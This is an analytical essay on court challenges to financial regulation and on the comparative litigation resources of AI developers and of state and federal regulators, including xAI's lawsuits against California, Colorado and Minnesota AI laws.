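The law requires the SEC to consider whether a rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit read this as a duty to assess a rule's economic effects as well as the agency could. The court found that the SEC had neither estimated what companies would spend opposing shareholders' nominees for the board nor explained why it couldn't. The SEC had also relied on mixed evidence that electing these nominees improves a company's performance, and had avoided the objection that unions and public pension funds might use nominations to win concessions for themselves.

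The SEC (2011) announced that it would not appeal and instead let shareholders propose proxy access one company at a time, under a separate rule change that nobody had challenged. By 2020 about three-quarters of the S&P 500 had adopted some version of proxy access, though shareholders have hardly ever used it to nominate anyone.

### Was the court right?

Masur and Posner (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, counted 25 articles attacking the decision. *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by Raso and Bruce Kraus, a former senior lawyer at the SEC, criticizes it in detail. The court had cited a "commenter" whose study found that companies with dissident directors did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers. It did not mention that the commenter was the Business Roundtable, or that paid consultants had written the study. The 40 percent figure came from an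 academic paper that had rejected the idea that contests over board seats destroy value. Cox and Baucom, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, argue more broadly that the court reviewed the SEC much more strictly than Congress had provided for.

Masur and Posner concede that the judges gave the paid report too much weight, but they think the SEC deserved to lose. The SEC had put a number on only one benefit, the $18,000 a shareholder would save on printing and postage in each contest. It had not estimated how many more rivals would run, how many would win, or how much difference they would make. Someone who owns 3 percent of a large company would hardly notice $18,000, so the rule might have achieved very little.

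I find Masur and Posner more convincing about the SEC's analysis. Even Kraus and Raso call the agency's failure to produce its own cost estimate puzzling. The later history of proxy access also suggests that the rule's benefits would have been small, although companies wrote the later versions themselves. But if the benefits were small, the costs probably would have been too, and the critics have a stronger case about what happens to a rule after a court sends it back.

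Their best example is a 2004 rule that required most mutual funds to have an independent chair. The D.C. Circuit faulted the SEC in 2005 for not estimating the cost. The SEC added an estimate within days and lost again in 2006, because the public had not had a chance to comment on the data. It then asked for comments, which confirmed that the cost was tiny. By that time the SEC had a new chairman, and it never proposed the rule again. When Kraus and Raso wrote in 2012, every challenge based on the SEC's duty to consider economic effects had succeeded, and the agency had not re-proposed any of the cancelled rules. (In one case Congress had removed its power to do so.)

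Challengers later used the same argument against other regulators. In 2016 MetLife, an insurer, persuaded a judge to cancel its designation as a company whose failure could endanger the financial system, partly because the regulators had refused to consider what the designation would cost it. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit gave the SEC 30 days to fix its analysis of a rule on share buybacks, and cancelled the rule when the agency missed the deadline.

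State agencies may be the next to have their economic analysis challenged in court. Bull (2023), in *Battling Overregulation in State Courts*, found that 41 states require some kind of economic analysis from their agencies, but that almost nobody had won a case by attacking it. Bull wrote the paper as a guide for people who want to try. The requirements apply to rules that agencies write, so a legislature can avoid this argument by putting the main duties in the statute.

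Court review has also had a good effect here. Masur and Posner cite research showing that the SEC's economic analysis improved considerably after 2011.

### An address in Texas

A company or association can generally sue a federal agency in the district where it is based. Many statutes that send cases straight to an appeals court have a similar rule. Usually only one challenger has to be local, and others from anywhere can join. To sue, an association must normally also show that the rule it is challenging injures at least one member, which the chemical industry failed to do in its asbestos case.

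| Rule | Local challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Department's fiduciary rule, 2016 | Texas Association of Business and several local chambers of commerce | The Fifth Circuit cancelled it in 2018 |
| SEC's private-fund adviser rules, 2023 | National Association of Private Fund Managers, Fort Worth | The Fifth Circuit cancelled them in 2024 |
| Consumer bureau's credit-card late-fee rule, 2024 | Fort Worth Chamber of Commerce | A Fort Worth judge blocked it in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025 |

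The Labor Department's fiduciary rule expanded the group of retirement savings advisers who had to put their customers' interests first. National finance groups challenged it in Dallas, alongside Texas groups. Trial judges in Washington, Kansas and Dallas all ruled for the department, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the Dallas ruling by two votes to one and cancelled the rule nationwide. The Trump administration did not appeal, and the appeals court refused to let three states and AARP, which represents older Americans, take over the defence. In 2024 the Biden administration tried again with a new rule, and two Texas judges suspended it before it took effect.

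In February 2022 the SEC proposed its private-fund rules, which would have made hedge funds and private equity firms give investors quarterly fee statements and would have restricted special deals for favoured investors. The National Association of Private Fund Managers registered as a Texas nonprofit that April, with a law firm's office in Fort Worth as its business address. The association claims to represent firms with more than $600 billion in assets but does not publish a list of members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Are Turning to Texas to Take On Gensler* (2024). Court filings have identified two members. One, HBK, has a Dallas office, but the association relied on its own address when it sued.

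Five other groups, including one based in London, joined the National Association of Private Fund Managers in challenging the SEC's private fund rules. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the association had a right to sue, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2024), the court held unanimously that the SEC had no authority to make the rules. The judges decided that one of the two clauses the agency relied on protected only retail customers. They cancelled the rules three months before the first compliance date, so no fund had to follow them. According to a former SEC general counsel cited by Bloomberg Law, 80 percent of the challenges to the SEC's rules under Gary Gensler were in the Fifth Circuit by February 2024.

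The late-fee rule came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the rule, the late fee that large card issuers could charge without justifying it by their costs would have fallen from at least $30 to $8. The bureau expected customers to save about $10 billion a year. Six groups sued in Fort Worth two days after the bureau issued the rule. Their connection to the city was the local chamber of commerce, which said its members included large card issuers.

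Judge Mark Pittman thought the case belonged in Washington and twice tried to transfer it there, but the Fifth Circuit stopped him both times. In May 2024, four days before the rule was due to take effect, he blocked the rule because the Fifth Circuit had held that the way Congress funded the bureau was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected that argument six days later, but Pittman kept the block in place and in December found that the rule probably violated the statute on card fees. In April 2025, after a change of government, the bureau's new leadership joined the challengers in asking him to cancel the rule. He did so the next day, eleven months after first blocking it.

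Lawyers for all sorts of causes look for sympathetic judges, which is legal. The complaint about fairness is stronger when an association's only obvious reason to be in a place is its court. Even after a government has won in three courts, a fourth can still strike down its rule everywhere.

### Payday lending: five and a half years of delay

Payday loans are small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. In October 2017 the CFPB issued a rule that required lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay. It also barred lenders from trying to take money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts, unless the borrower gave new permission. Lenders had until August 2019 to comply.

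The bureau dropped the affordability check, the more important part of the rule, after an election changed its leadership. Mick Mulvaney, whom President Trump had chosen to run the bureau, announced in January 2018 that it would reconsider the rule. The bureau postponed the affordability check in 2019 and revoked it in July 2020, though it kept the limits on withdrawals.

Meanwhile, a trade association for payday lenders and its Texas affiliate had sued in Austin. In November 2018, the judge suspended the whole rule at the request of both sides. The table shows why the withdrawal limits did not apply until 67 months after August 2019.

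| Period | What kept the limits from applying | Cause | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 to July 2020 | The suspension both sides had requested, while the bureau reconsidered | Agency reconsideration | 11 |
| July 2020 to October 2022 | The suspension continued while courts considered the lenders' claims | Courts | 27 |
| October 2022 to May 2024 | The Fifth Circuit cancelled the rule over the bureau's funding | Funding fight | 19 |
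| May 2024 to March 2025 | Lenders had the preparation time left over from 2018 | Courts | 10 |

The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without a yearly vote in Congress. The Fifth Circuit rejected all the lenders' other arguments but held that this arrangement was unconstitutional, and that the bureau therefore could not have lawfully made the rule. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Because the funding dispute was part of the lenders' lawsuit, the lawsuit accounts for 56 of the 67 months, during which it blocked limits that turned out to be lawful. The lawsuit played no part in the loss of the affordability check.

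The withdrawal limits finally took effect on 30 March 2025, two days after the bureau announced that enforcing them would not be a priority. Opponents of the bureau's funding had failed to defeat it in court, but that July they reduced it through Congress, which cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

### The bank capital proposal: a threat to sue

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. Bank lobbyists ran television advertisements against the plan and prepared for court. In September their trade groups told the regulators that the proposal violated the Administrative Procedure Act because it relied on unpublished data. A court in Georgia later blocked the FDA's cigarette warnings for the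 same reason. The banks' side also hired Eugene Scalia, who won the proxy-access, fiduciary and private-fund cases.

In October the regulators extended the comment period and began collecting more data from the banks. In September 2024 the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, announced a rewritten plan that would raise the biggest banks' requirements by about 9 percent. The regulators had not finished it by the presidential election, and their new leaders started over.

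Nobody can say how much of the drop from 16 to 9 percent came from the threat of a lawsuit, because members of Congress from both parties, housing groups and some of the Fed's governors also objected to the plan. The new data collection is better evidence of the threat's effect, because it addressed a specific legal complaint. The banks had gained a delay of more than a year and a weaker proposal without filing a case.

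The Fed faced a similar threat over its stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and help set how much capital it must hold. *Banks Sue Fed Over Stress Tests* reports that on 23 December 2024 the Fed promised to make the tests more transparent, "in view of the evolving legal landscape". Bank groups, including the Ohio bankers' association, sued in Ohio the next day anyway. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models for comment.

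### Why banks rarely sue their supervisors

Individual banks are much more cautious than their associations about suing regulators. *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation* (Zaring, 2023) finds that banks rarely, if ever, sue to overturn a rule or contest a penalty. Many people in the industry attribute this to fear. Meg Tahyar, a bank lawyer, said in 2022 that banks are afraid to sue the agencies that examine them and worry about retaliation (Davis Polk, *Margaret Tahyar quoted in Politico on relationship between banks and regulators*).

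Zaring, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that banks and their supervisors both want a financial system that can survive a crisis. Parrillo gives a similar explanation for why meat processors and airlines stay out of court. Bank supervision is secretive, and Zaring thinks banks should sue more often, partly so that the public can see that they and the government are not always on the same side.

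His finding describes the past better than the present. In American Banker's *Banks' Increasing Willingness to Sue Their Regulators Might Backfire* (2024), a journalist recalled that banks almost never used to sue their regulators. But in February 2024 bank associations went to court in Texas against the Fed and two other regulators over new rules on lending in poorer neighbourhoods, and a judge blocked the rules the next month. Starling Insights' *Will More US Banks Sue Their Regulators Going Forward?* (2024) reports that Peter Conti-Brown, a professor at the Wharton School, expects a recent Supreme Court decision to encourage many more such suits.

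Most of these plaintiffs were associations, which are not examined and so do not risk offending an examiner. An association can also challenge a rule on behalf of the whole industry, whereas a bank that contests its own examination must do so under its own name. Close supervision therefore seems to discourage suits over particular decisions more than suits over general rules.

### The climate rule: an agency that stopped defending itself

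In March 2024 the SEC voted 3–2 to make public companies disclose the risks climate change posed to their business. The rule also required larger companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions if these mattered to investors. Energy companies, business groups and Republican-led states sued in several appeals courts, and a lottery sent the cases to the Eighth Circuit. In April the SEC voluntarily suspended the rule, saying it wanted to avoid uncertainty while the judges considered it.

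The suspension caused little delay at first, because the largest companies' first disclosures would have covered 2025. But it gave companies less reason to prepare, and the rule was still on hold when the government changed. In March 2025 the SEC, now with a Republican majority, voted to stop defending the rule. A group of Democratic-led states stayed in the case to argue for it.

The SEC did not repeal the rule, a step that would have required a new economic analysis, which the rule's supporters could have challenged. In July 2025 it asked the court to decide the case without the SEC defending the rule. The judges refused in September and put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence. Meanwhile, the SEC's own suspension kept the rule from applying.

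## Comparing what AI developers and their regulators can spend

A frontier AI developer could pay for a lawsuit against a state law with about an hour's revenue. A large state can also afford to defend the law, because such cases depend mainly on legal argument and need only a few lawyers. The gap in wealth matters more for small states and in cases that need expert evidence. The federal government instead has a staffing problem, because many of the lawyers who defend its rules have left.

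### What the developers have

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year on revenue of $33.2 billion, though $94 billion of the loss was an accounting charge. It has also committed $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within a year. The cost of a lawsuit is trivial compared with bills of that size. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is even richer, with revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025.

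Companies rarely publish what they spend on lawsuits, so a trade association's finances are a better guide to the cost. NetChoice, which large internet companies fund, is the industry's main litigator against state laws. Korey Clark, who compiles a newsletter on state legislation for LexisNexis, counted ten NetChoice suits by 2024 and temporary injunctions in nine of them. Members can raise money for this quickly. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Netchoice* show that the association's revenue rose from $3.2 million in 2020 to $34.1 million in 2022, then fell to $15.3 million in 2023. Impala's *NetChoice*, a profile on a site about nonprofit funding, gives $22.6 million for 2024.

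NetChoice spent about $79 million in total from 2021 to 2024. If all of it had gone to those ten suits, each would have cost just under $8 million. The true cost per suit is probably much lower because the money also paid for lobbying and other work, although members may have paid some of the lawyers directly, which would raise it.

### Who would defend an AI rule

Two states have laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Both require developers to disclose information and report safety incidents. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *The new frontier* that New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's closely. The two states can therefore share arguments if companies sue, but a loss in one would help challengers in the other.

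California's attorney general would defend SB 53. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026‑27 Budget* (2026) shows that the governor proposed $691 million for the attorney general's legal services, about half of the department's budget. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists 533 positions in that office's emergency management programme, but they mainly handle disasters such as fires and earthquakes. New York put its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The state's attorney general has around 700 lawyers.

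Many states have far less to spend. Maryland's attorney general, for example, spent $86.5 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Office of the Attorney General*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies general consumer-protection law to AI companies. Congress gave it about $426 million for 2025, which also had to cover its work on mergers and monopolies. If a federal agency wrote an AI rule, the Justice Department's Federal Programs Branch would probably defend it. Reuters' *Two-thirds of the DOJ unit defending Trump policies in court have quit* (2025) found that 69 of the branch's roughly 110 lawyers had left or announced they would leave between the November 2024 election and July 2025.

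The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. In 2025, the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff. The Commission's own legal service defends its decisions, so the AI Office does not have to supply the lawyers.

| Organization | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Nolan |
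| NetChoice | Revenue, 2024 | $22.6 million | Impala |
| California attorney general | Legal services, proposed for 2026–27 | $691 million | Legislative Analyst's Office |
| Maryland attorney general | Whole office, fiscal 2025 | $86.5 million | Maryland General Assembly |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management programme, 2026 | $271 million | California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review |
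| FTC | Whole agency, fiscal 2025 | About $426 million | Congress's appropriation |
| EU AI Office | Staff, 2025 | More than 125 people | European Commission |
| Federal Programs Branch | Lawyers before the departures | About 110 people | Reuters |
| FDA tobacco centre | Industry fees per year | $712 million | Tobacco Control Act |

Neither side could spend its whole total on fighting the other in court. California's $691 million covers all of its lawyers' work, from criminal appeals to advice for state agencies, and a developer spends most of its revenue on computing. The cost of an actual case is a better guide to what each side might spend.

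### What a case costs

The closest precedent for a court fight over SB 53 is X Corp.'s challenge to a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. X sued in September 2023, lost its first request for an injunction and then won part of its case on appeal. Under a federal civil-rights statute, a challenger who wins such a claim is entitled to legal fees. The California Legislature's *SB 251* (2025) records that the state agreed to pay X's lawyers $345,576 when the case ended in March 2025. The two sides settled on that amount, so X may have spent more, and California also had to pay its own lawyers.

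States that hire private firms pay sums of a similar size:

- Florida set aside $80,000 to defend its 2021 social media law, then raised the limit to $1.03 million. It had paid $848,800 by the time it had lost in the trial court and on appeal, according to Techdirt's *Ron DeSantis Continues To Waste Taxpayer Funds*. The case later went to the Supreme Court, so the final bill was presumably higher.
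- Alabama sought $975,000 for the same firm, Cooper & Kirk, to help defend its ban on gender-affirming care for minors. Alabama Political Reporter's *AG’s office requests $975,000 for external counsel on transgender healthcare case* (2024) gives the rate as $195 an hour, at which the money would buy 5,000 hours.
- Texas capped the largest outside contract of Ken Paxton's first five years as attorney general at $500,000, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office’s work* (2025).

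California's own lawyers cost about as much. Bernstein reports in *How do we assess the millions California spends in its legal wars* that the state's staff spent 92,212 hours on disputes with the federal government in the 2024–25 budget year, at a cost of $20.4 million, or about $221 an hour. Between the inauguration and the end of November 2025, they spent about 154,000 hours and the state brought roughly 50 suits. That averages around 3,000 hours per suit, or about $680,000 at the same hourly rate. The full cost of a suit could be higher, because other states shared the work on many of them, or lower, because the hours include letters and supporting briefs in other people's cases.

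A state should therefore expect to spend up to about $1 million of its own on a constitutional challenge that goes through one appeal. If it loses, it may owe the challenger about the same amount. So $2 million is a reasonable allowance for a case that depends on legal argument.

A case about disputed facts can cost much more. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office agreed to pay up to $903,231 for a single expert on penalties and other financial remedies in its suits against social media companies. A challenge to an AI law could become this kind of case if the judge wanted evidence of whether the law reduces a real danger or how much compliance would cost.

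### One case, several cases or one in every state

California can clearly afford one case. Two million dollars is 0.3 percent of its legal services budget, and even five cases at once would take about 1.5 percent. Its lawyers already handle many more than that. In July 2026 they had 63 active suits against the federal government and were defending 11 others, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report* (2026). The department had received $19.2 million from a special fund for this work and had spent none of it on outside lawyers.

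The caseload has strained the attorney general's office, which said its team was working overtime. The department requested another $10 million to hire 31 people, 27 of them attorneys. The final state budget provides $13.9 million a year for cases against the federal government, on top of an older $2.5 million, according to the California State Budget's *Criminal Justice and Judicial Branch*. An AI case would compete with those suits for experienced lawyers.

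Maryland could also afford one case, which would take about 2 percent of its attorney general's budget. Five would take more than 11 percent, and the office would have to drop other work or ask the legislature for money. But a small state is unlikely to have five AI laws that companies think are worth challenging at the same time. Its risk is legal costs it did not plan for, as happened in Florida, which set aside less than a tenth of what it eventually spent.

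If companies sued in every state, they would pay for fifty cases while each state paid only for its own. At the high estimate of $8 million per suit, the companies would spend $400 million, which is nearly twenty times NetChoice's 2024 revenue but only a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue. The industry can afford to sue everywhere, and later suits would cost less because lawyers can reuse their briefs. States can reuse arguments too, though each has to defend its own statute before its own judge.

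States have pooled their lawyers effectively as plaintiffs. In August 2026 a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement with Meta (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Nebraska ran its part of that litigation without outside attorneys and expects up to $201 million over ten years, according to the radio station 105.3 The Bone (2026). On 14 October eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

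These cases show that a richer opponent does not automatically exhaust a state. They are a weaker guide to defending a law, because a state that sues can win enough money to justify the expense and can hire a firm that takes its fee from the winnings. A state that successfully defends an AI law wins no money to cover its legal costs.

### The federal government's missing lawyers

More than 10,000 lawyers, about one in five, left the federal government between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Agencies hired only about 3,200, according to a New York Times analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sees striking exodus of legal talent* (2026). The Justice Department lost a fifth of its lawyers, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary of the same data.

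Some reports put the loss higher. ABA Journal's *Justice Department faces lawyer staffing crisis, causing delays* repeats a claim that the department had shrunk from about 10,000 attorneys to little more than half that by September 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the employment data, which show that the department still had more than a quarter of the government's 37,000 lawyers, or over 9,000, in March 2026. The Durango Herald reports that the department said in January it had hired more than 3,400 career attorneys.

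Even on the lower count, the Federal Programs Branch has lost much of its experienced staff, including at least 10 of its 23 supervisors. Former members told Reuters that the workload was punishing and that they had to defend policies some of them thought had no legal justification. Higher pay would not resolve the second complaint. Justice Department lawyers have repeatedly asked courts for more time in various cases. When a judge has already blocked a challenged rule, each extension the government needs keeps the block in place longer.

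Some of the lawyers who left the federal government have gone to work for states. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, hired 22 former federal lawyers in a year. A federal AI rule would therefore have fewer experienced lawyers to defend it than in 2024, but a state law may now have more.

### What more money does not buy

A state needs engineers to help write AI rules, and it needs people who can explain in court why a particular safety test or report is useful. The people best able to do this can earn several times a government salary at an AI developer. A larger budget lets an agency hire more people at the salaries the law allows, but the agency can match a developer's offer to a particular engineer only if the legislature changes the pay rules.

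Outside experts fill part of the gap. Kentucky could hire an accountant from a firm that works for many clients. Outside experts on the newest AI models are scarcer than accountants, and many depend on the developers for jobs, research money or access to the models.

Regulators also have less information than developers. A regulator without special powers sees a finished model from outside, as a customer does, while the developer holds its test results, training records and incident logs. The state may be able to demand some of these documents during a lawsuit, but a judge often decides whether to block a law within weeks of the filing, when the state has had little chance to check the company's account of what compliance would cost. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 reduce this disadvantage over time, so a company that blocks one at the outset also keeps the state from getting information it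 could use in the next case.

### The FDA's tobacco centre as a test

The FDA's Center for Tobacco Products is an example of a regulator with ample, secure funding. Tobacco companies pay for it through fees that the 2009 Tobacco Control Act fixed in advance, so a hostile Congress or a bad budget year can't easily reduce them. The fees rose from $477 million in 2012 to $712 million in 2019 and have stayed at that level since, though inflation reduces their real value. The centre has more money each year than California's attorney general has for legal services.

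The cigarette warnings are still not in force. The FDA's tobacco centre was entitled to about $4.2 billion in fees over the seven budget years between losing its first rule in 2012 and proposing a second in 2019. Few of the mistakes that then stopped the second rule had much to do with money. The FDA chose eleven warnings when Congress had listed nine, and it did not publish its raw data, although publishing it would have cost very little.

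Funding may still help a regulator defend its rules. The centre had to regulate every tobacco product on sale, so the warnings received only a small share of the fees. Its research also helped on one point, because the Fifth Circuit upheld the pictures against the speech claim that had defeated the 2011 rule. And the FDA could not use the fees to hire a different legal team, since Justice Department lawyers represent it in court. But the case does show that a well-funded AI regulator could still face long delays. Money would help it most if it spent some early on people who look for legal defects in draft rules.

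### When Washington sides with the company

A state that defends an AI law may now also have to argue against the federal government. On 9 January 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with President Trump's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Bondi told it to argue that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. Its members come from offices including the Solicitor General's and the Civil Division, which contains the depleted Federal Programs Branch.

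The Task Force cannot suspend a state law by itself. The law firm BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that the executive order behind it does not displace state laws, which remain enforceable until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The argument that federal regulations override state law is also weak where the federal government has written few AI regulations.

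The department has so far done less against California than the mandate might suggest. None of the 11 cases that California was defending in July 2026 was about an AI law; they concerned matters such as egg sales, oil drilling and handguns. That month the administration also put forward a proposal against state AI laws that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the department backed a company's suit rather than bringing its own, filing a brief for Elon Musk's xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). In November it created another AI task force with a different job, coordinating enforcement cases that involve AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates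 new task force to police AI misuse*).

A supporting brief costs the Justice Department little, and a state lawyer might need a few weeks to answer it. The department's involvement could have a larger effect on who sues. Parrillo found that companies avoid suing over rules that protect their customers partly because a suit makes their products look dangerous. A developer that advertises its safety has the same reason to stay out of court, but if the department attacks the law, the developer can benefit without putting its name on the case. That help may end when the administration changes. The department sued California over net neutrality in 2018 and dropped the case in 2021, under a new president.

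## What AI companies' lawsuits have achieved so far

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued three states over their AI laws between December 2025 and July 2026. It has not yet persuaded a court to block any of the laws over a state's objection, and those in California and Minnesota remain in force. Colorado agreed within three weeks to suspend enforcement. It then replaced its law with a narrower one, though its governor had been asking for changes since 2024.

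X Corp., which runs Musk's social network and has belonged to xAI since 2025, did better with an older suit against a California law on election deepfakes. In the table, Bonta, Weiser and Ellison are the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Minnesota.

| Case | Law | Filed | First main ruling | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp. v. Bonta | California's election-deepfake law | 14 November 2024 | 5 August 2025 | 264 | The judge struck the law down, and California appealed |
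| xAI v. Bonta | California's training-data law | 29 December 2025 | 4 March 2026 | 65 | The judge refused an injunction, and xAI appealed |
| xAI v. Weiser | Colorado's AI Act | 9 April 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 18 | The judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request |
| xAI v. Ellison | Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools | 27 July 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 39 | The judge refused an injunction, and xAI appealed |

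The three xAI rulings came quickly because they decided only what should happen while each case was pending. None of the cases has reached a final judgment.

### California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop each AI system they offer the public. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, fifteen months after the governor signed it.

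In its lawsuit against California's attorney general, xAI claimed that the state's training data law was too vague, compelled speech, and took private property by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much detail California can demand, which the law does not specify. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and posted fairly general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI would probably have to show why a similar summary would hurt it more than its competitors, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*. xAI has also published a summary, which names only broad groups of sources, according to *Can California force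 AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The company argues that even a partial account could show rivals what data to collect. Its argument about older models is stronger, because the law covers systems released since January 2022, before developers could have known they would have to disclose anything.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

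His ruling on compelled speech was less favorable to California. xAI asked for strict scrutiny, which is harsher than either test in the cigarette cases. It requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Bernal instead treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He applied the intermediate *Central Hudson* test rather than the lenient one under which the FDA's warning pictures were upheld, since the Supreme Court has used the lenient test only against misleading advertising. He thought it too early to say whether the law demanded more than it needed to, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

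xAI appealed on 17 March, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, eleven months after xAI sued. California has lost no time so far, because the duty to publish has applied throughout.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could endanger not only California's training-data law but also the disclosure duties in the state's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief on California's side, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low". A ruling against California would bind only courts in the western states, although judges in New York and Illinois would read it carefully.

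SB 53 is probably more exposed to this kind of claim than the training-data law, because it asks developers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which involves judgment as well as fact. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about what is harmful. In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report their emissions but blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). But when the court ruled for X Corp. in 2024 over its content moderation reports, it suggested that a state could make a company disclose policies it already has, and much of SB 53 asks for something close to that.

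### Colorado's AI Act: how much did the suit cause?

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using these systems had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' effects. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

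The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first court challenge to a state AI law. It made only the equal protection argument, saying that the law pressed companies to discriminate to avoid unequal results and exempted systems designed to increase diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, note that the department's press statement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force, although the suit may well have come from the same policy.

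On the day the Justice Department intervened, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser joined the department and xAI in asking the court to suspend the case schedule, because the legislature might soon replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April and barred the state from enforcing the law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued.

Those dates make the suit look very effective. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, think the repeal was probably a response to the industry's opposition, the suit, the Justice Department's involvement and a December 2025 executive order from President Trump that singled out Colorado's law. But Colorado had been trying to rewrite the law for two years before xAI sued:

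- **May 2024:** Polis signed the law "with reservations" and asked the legislature to amend it, according to Argento and Gordon (2026), in *Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Law Could Be on the Chopping Block*.
- **August 2025:** Lawmakers met in a special session, failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the start date from February to June 2026.
- **17 March 2026:** Polis endorsed a framework that replaced the audit requirements with transparency notices. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reports his statement that a group of industry and consumer advocates had backed it unanimously.

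The March framework already contained the main changes 23 days before the suit. In April Brianna Titone, a state representative who had co-sponsored the 2024 law, predicted that a rewrite would pass before the old version took effect (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). So the suit probably had little effect on the new law's content. It may have helped the bill pass, since lawmakers had failed to agree the year before and the old law now faced a federal lawsuit. But the suspension also removed the 30 June deadline that was pushing them to act. The threat of federal litigation is harder to rule out as a cause, because Trump's order came three months before the working group finished.

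The new law is much narrower. It drops the risk management programmes and the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What Colorado gave up

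Colorado's agreement with xAI may matter more for the new law than it did for the old one. The old law never reached its start date, so the suspension delayed nothing. But the order also covers any law that replaces the old one. The state cannot penalize violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling, and xAI has not had to make that request yet.

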